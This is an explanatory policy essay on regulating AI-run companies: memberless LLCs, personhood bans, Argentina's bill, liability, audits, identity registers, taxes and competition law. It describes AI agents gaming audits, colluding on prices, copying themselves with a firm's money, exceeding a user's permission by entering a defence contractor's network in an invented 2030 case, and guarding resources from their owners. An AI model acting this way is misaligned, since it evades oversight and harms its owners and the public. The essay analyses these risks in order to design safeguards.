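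### Companies without people

In much of the United States, a company may be able to exist without any human members. The form to use would be the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can lose only what they put in. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, under which the LLC does whatever a piece of software decides.
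3. The founder transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The last step is doubtful. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) points out that under a model law used by more than 20 states, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but its operating agreement can change or remove this limit. New York's default is 180 days, which the agreement can also change. The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, whatever the statute's wording. Bayern replies that a founder could set up two LLCs that own each other and then leave both, so that each still had a member. He also doubts that many people could challenge the arrangement, since someone who sold a house to such an LLC, for example, would have been paid and would have little to complain about.

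A legislature could require every LLC to have a human member, but this might change little. Bayern gives the example of an LLC whose thousands of members can act only unanimously, which in practice leaves the software in charge. The rules for ordinary corporations are stricter. Delaware requires their directors to be human, as *How to Count AIs* notes.

A memberless LLC would still have to obey the law, and a state could dissolve it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) worries that governments would not know which companies to look at. Most US states were selling anonymous companies when he wrote, so officials could not tell whether a person or a program controlled one. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them. But criminals can already hide behind anonymous companies, so better ownership records would be useful even if he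 is wrong about AI.

People who back a firm without registering it risk having to pay its debts themselves. bZx was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an investor-run group whose rules are written as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. After it lost customers' money, the customers argued that it was legally a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for all the debts. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that a federal court in California accepted that a DAO could be a general partnership. Backers of an AI-run firm therefore have good reason to register it, which gives governments a chance to set conditions.

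### Bans on personhood and Argentina's bill

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws against legal personhood for AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists a personhood ban among the bills Tennessee's governor signed, but The Regulatory Review still described the state's bill as pending in late June.

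Bans on AI personhood probably do little to stop AI-run firms. They prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. But an AI-run firm does not need that recognition, because the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. An Ohio bill would go further by barring AI from being a manager or owning property, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

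The Regulatory Review criticises the bans for permanently settling a question about consciousness that researchers are still studying. But companies can already own property and sue even though nobody thinks they have feelings, so lawmakers can decide whether AI may run a company separately from whether it deserves moral concern.

No country appears to have opened its company law specifically to AI-run firms by September 2026. Argentina had come closest, but its bill was still in the Senate. President Milei defended the bill in June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have even more need of a company with assets they can claim. He also thought an AI that treated bankruptcy like death would take fewer risks than a human executive who feared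 prison. The first argument works only if the company has enough assets. The second is uncertain, because a manager desperate to avoid bankruptcy might hide losses or gamble to recover them.

In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, promised to change the bill to require responsible humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In September more than 30 civil-society groups complained that the changes had still not appeared, C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports. They wanted the Senate to delete the automated company from the bill. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) adds that they asked for a rule requiring a person to authorise, in advance and in writing, every significant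 decision a company takes using AI.

### Who pays when an agent does harm?

A firm normally has to honour a contract its agent signs within the agent's authority, but vague instructions make that authority hard to define. Shahidi and colleagues describe two main approaches to liability for accidents. Under negligence liability, the person who relied on the AI pays only if they were careless. Under strict liability, the firm that developed or deployed it pays regardless of fault. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software and later updates, so a maker remains responsible after it delivers the first version.

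Strict liability is simpler for victims because they don't have to prove that someone should have foreseen what an opaque system would do. But it doesn't deter a firm that has little to lose. Suppose an AI-run delivery firm has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 million. An annual safety check that costs $3,000 would halve that chance, preventing an average of $5,000 of harm a year.

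A firm with $1 million in assets would pay for the check because it would save itself $5,000. A firm with $200,000 can lose no more than that, so it would skip the check, which would save it only $1,000. Its costs would then be lower than its careful rival's, and it could take the rival's customers. A minimum capital rule prevents careless firms from displacing careful ones this way. In the example, a minimum of $600,000 is just enough to make the check worth buying.

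Such a rule could fail if the firm's managers spent or moved the capital before the accident. It would also keep out honest newcomers who did not have $600,000. Compulsory insurance would be easier for them to afford, because the insurer could charge a small yearly premium, and it could still require the safety check. The Argentine groups want both insurance and mandatory audits in any future law for AI-run companies.

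Insurance works badly when many firms fail together. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million accident, an insurer covering them all can expect about $100 million of claims in a normal year. If all of them use the same model and a fault in it causes an accident at every one, the claims come to $10 billion. Regulators would have to limit how many of an insurer's clients used one model, or the government would have to cover the largest losses.

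### A person who answers for the firm

Argentina's draft requires AI-run companies to have a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, in addition to the representative and promoter, Stanciuc reports. Courts cannot imprison software, but they can question these people and in some cases punish them. This prevents the form of displacement in which courts keep their powers but have nobody to use them on.

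Firms could evade the rule by hiring someone to sign everything without knowing what the firm does. One man with no savings could make $100,000 a year by signing for 500 companies at $200 each, and victims could recover little from him. A government could limit how many firms a person may represent and require that the person be able to stop each firm's agents. The threat of punishment would then give the representative a reason to use that power.

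But the law would have to be fair to the representative. If Argentina made one person liable for everything an agent did, including what nobody could have foreseen, careful people might refuse the job and leave it to people with nothing to lose. Liability for failing to supervise would be easier to defend. It would also add a penalty for dropping supervision to the boards' game about check-ins, where each company gains by dropping it before its rivals do.

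The Argentine groups' proposal that people approve every significant decision would give more protection, but how much depends on what counts as significant. A firm that makes hundreds of such decisions a day would need a team of reviewers. With only one, either the firm would slow down greatly or the reviewer would sign off on decisions without reviewing them.

### Finding out which AI did it

*How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case set in 2030. A woman lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. It creates 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and every company denies that its system made the decision.

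The law needs both "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a person, and "thick" identity, which picks out an AI with lasting goals so that a penalty reaches the AI responsible. To provide both, *How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. Its contracts and payments would be valid only with a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions, such as letting a purchasing agent spend up to $500 a day.

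The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its agents needed. Its manager would therefore have reason to keep the certificate away from agents with other goals, and A-corps that failed to do this would tend to go bankrupt. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents that respond to fines.

A register like this would stop AI-run firms from taking over a market without anyone knowing who was behind them. Wyoming already has a modest version. According to Dilendorf's *DAO Lawyers*, DAOs that register there as LLCs must identify themselves as DAOs in their names and keep a registered agent in the state. Identity checks could also make it harder for a firm to influence a government by posing as thousands of citizens. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system that scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different human,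 though it would help little unless most people joined.

The certificate controls only actions that need legal recognition, so a contract without it would be void, but it would not prevent a break-in. Owners could also hide behind relatives or other companies, which was LoPucki's concern. Competition that eliminates badly run A-corps might favour those that guard their resources most closely, even from their owners.

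Keeping records of past behaviour raises further problems. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Permanent records could also send all the business to a few agents with long histories. If agents can falsify their records, honest behaviour may collapse. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which it always collapses among long-lived players.

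### Audits and private regulators

An audit could catch problems that neither owners nor customers notice, such as an agent that gradually spends more of a firm's income on copies of itself. It might also uncover secret payments to politicians and so help prevent capture. An auditor would need the firm's decision logs and bank records, and probably access to the model that runs it.

For regulators, getting access to the model is the hardest part. Hadfield and Koh explain that a regulator can test a finished car without knowing how the factory works. But a government laboratory cannot afford to rebuild a leading AI model, and regulators cannot learn enough from the model's outputs alone. They also need the training data and methods, which companies treat as trade secrets. Drug inspectors and tax officials already see confidential information because the law defines what they are checking for.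 Governments do not yet know what to require for AI, and they may need the companies' confidential information to find out.

Firms can also prepare for a scheduled test. Hadfield and Koh point out that banks tend to game the stress tests regulators use to check whether a bank could survive a crisis. An AI-run firm might do this better than a bank, especially if the auditor's AI ran on the same model as the firm's and had the same blind spots. Surprise audits of real transactions would be harder to game.

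Governments may also lack the staff and expertise to regulate AI. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation to deal with this. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. If the scheme also covered AI-run firms, it could prevent one kind of regulatory capture, in which officials depend on the industry for all their technical advice.

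Private regulators have an incentive to please the firms that pay them. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Suppose a private regulator has a licence worth $50 million and could attract $2 million of new business by being lenient. If the government has a 5% chance of noticing and withdrawing the licence, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the regulator stays strict. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is only $1 million, so being lenient is profitable. The government would still need enough experts of its own to check the private regulators' results.

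### Taxes and public shareholdings

Taxes and public shareholdings would protect people's share of output if wages fell. Suppose AI-run firms make $200 billion a year in profit in a country of 10 million people. A 25% tax on profits would raise $50 billion, or $5,000 per person. A public fund that owned 25% of the firms would receive the same amount if the firms paid out all their profits.

A firm that reinvests all its profits still pays tax, but it pays no dividend to a public fund that holds its shares, though the fund then owns part of a growing company. If the firm moves its profits to a country with lower taxes, the tax revenue disappears, but the fund keeps its shares. Shares may also give the public a vote in how the firm behaves, which a tax does not.

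Shares have their own weaknesses. A firm's managers could dilute the fund's holding by selling new shares cheaply. The fund could also create a form of capture, because the government would gain when the firms raised prices, and a minister who relied on dividends from a monopoly might be slow to break it up. Holding small stakes in many firms and making the fund's managers independent of the government would reduce this conflict of interest.

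Token taxes, which charge firms for using AI, would be harder to avoid than profit taxes if data centres collected them, because a firm can move its profits on paper more easily than it can hide its computing. But they would take a larger share of some firms' profits than others'. A 10% tax on $1 million of AI use costs $100,000, which is 1% of a $10 million profit but twice a $50,000 profit. A firm with the smaller profit might close or raise its prices.

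### Competition law without proof of agreement

Competition authorities usually look for an agreement, but pricing agents can keep prices high without one. A new rule could let them judge what the software does instead, without having to show intent. A regulator could run a firm's pricing agent in a simulation of the firm's market, cut a rival's price, and see whether the agent punishes the cut and then returns to a high price. Such a rule would help buyers get their share of the savings from AI management.

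Punishment is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, because a seller trying to keep its customers also responds to a rival's price cut. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 markets are collusive, and the test flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 collusive markets and 95 competitive ones, so about two thirds of the accusations would be false. The test would be better used to choose markets for closer investigation than to impose fines automatically.

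A second approach is to regulate the agents' suppliers. Hadfield and Koh warn that a company could sell agents to several competitors precisely because the agents keep prices high when they compete with one another. A regulator could forbid one supplier from setting prices for most of the sellers in a market, or require it to use separate data for each seller. Ohio is considering a ban on using AI to coordinate retail and rental prices among competitors. How much the ban would add depends on whether courts interpret "coordinate" to include agents that only react to each other's prices.

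### A separate economy for agents

Another approach is to limit how closely AI-run firms connect with the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes markets of AI agents by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how freely they exchange with the human economy. The current path leads to a market that nobody designed and that is fully open. The main reason to build a separate market would be to stop its crises from spreading to the human economy.

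Suppose thousands of AI-run wholesalers use the same forecasting model, which badly overestimates demand. They buy too much stock and cannot repay half of what they owe. In the open design, a human-run bank has lent them $10 billion. In the separated design, the wholesalers borrow mostly from other AI-run firms, and a regulator caps the bank's loans to them at $1 billion.

| | Open | Separated |
|---|---|---|
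| Bank's capital before the crisis | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Bank's loss | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Bank's capital afterwards | −$1 billion | $3.5 billion |

The open bank fails and stops lending. A bakery that relied on its loans to pay staff between large orders can no longer pay them, although it never dealt with an AI-run firm. The separated bank keeps lending, and most of the loss stays with other AI-run firms. But limits on lending do not protect people who depend on the wholesalers' goods. If a hospital buys its gloves from them, the gloves may stop arriving under either design.

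A regulator could add a gateway where agents exchange their own currency for dollars, with a limit of perhaps $200 million a day. If agents tried to take out $2 billion after bad news, the withdrawals would take 10 days, giving officials time to investigate. But agents that expected a queue might rush to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

*Virtual Agent Economies* treats coordination as the main difficulty. Each bank earns more by lending more to AI-run firms, and its loans add little to the overall danger. If nine banks keep to a voluntary limit on this lending, the tenth can take the business they turn down. The limit therefore has to be compulsory, and AI-run firms that want more credit will lobby against it.

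Complete separation would have a worse problem. If AI-run firms traded only with each other, people would be safe from the firms' crises but would get none of their output, and the firms would learn to operate without people. That would be close to the production web. A better gateway would let goods, dividends and taxes through easily while limiting debts, and perhaps also the firms' purchases of land and energy that people need.

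### Laws that apply only to developers

Several recent laws regulate companies that build AI but not firms run by AI. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act, for example, limit the term "large frontier developer" to companies with over $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). From January 2027, these companies must take steps to stop users from creating biological weapons or autonomous hacking tools, check those steps every year and report incidents. An AI-run retailer with $1 billion in sales would have none of these duties if it rented its model from somebody else.

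This makes sense for biological weapons, since a developer can build protections into a model before anyone uses it. It would not stop a firm from fixing prices or giving away its owner's money. General laws on wages, tax and competition still apply to AI-run firms, just as the old ban on onion futures applied to Claudius. The gaps are mostly in enforcement, because those laws assume that someone at the firm can respond to official letters or be deterred by fines.

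### Firms that can move

A country's rules on who may run a company are easy to escape. In the United States, courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it registered, so if one state allowed AI-run firms, they could operate in all of them. LoPucki thinks it is virtually impossible for any government to regulate whether software controls a company, because governments compete for registrations and companies can move easily. Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, argues that Europe could lose its AI production unless it changes its company law too, according to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*.

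Rules on what a company does are harder to escape, because a country can apply them to any company with customers there. Suppose a firm sells $100 million of software a year and keeps 20% as profit. If one country accounts for 40% of its sales, the firm earns $8 million a year there and would accept up to that much in extra costs to stay. It would leave a country with 1% of its sales if the rules there cost more than $200,000 a year.

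Large markets can therefore set rules alone, but small countries have more influence when they act together. If 10 countries with 1% each adopted the same rules, and complying once satisfied all 10, the firm would accept costs of up to $2 million. Such an agreement need not include every government. Its members could bar companies from trading in their markets if the companies' home country did not identify a human owner, which would make registration in a permissive country less valuable. Members would still have to block payments to firms that sold online without permission, most naturally through banks.

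### What strict rules would cost

Rules that protect people from AI-run firms can also protect existing companies from competition. If an audit costs $500,000 a year, it adds 0.05% to the costs of a firm that spends $1 billion a year, but 50% to those of a firm that spends $1 million. Large companies might therefore support such a rule. Shahidi and colleagues warn that regulation can entrench established firms in this way, and that too much of it could slow useful applications. Milei argues that giving AI-run firms a legal form might lead to more and smaller companies, because he expects AI to make it easier to start a business.

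Banning AI-run firms would also deny buyers cheaper goods and services. If an AI-run firm could prepare a tax return for $60 instead of $100, and a million people would use it each year, a ban would cost them $40 million a year. A ban might be worthwhile for a firm that runs a power grid, where one failure could cost more than decades of savings. For a firm that prepares tax returns, carrying insurance and paying for its mistakes would be a cheaper safeguard.

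Governments could spare small firms by applying the costliest rules only above a certain size, as New York does for AI developers. But a firm with $600 million in revenue could avoid a $500 million limit by splitting in two, which is easy when copying the management costs almost nothing. The limit would have to apply to the combined revenue of all firms with the same owner. It might also have to apply to the combined revenue of firms that the same set of agents controls, which a regulator could find only with a reliable register.
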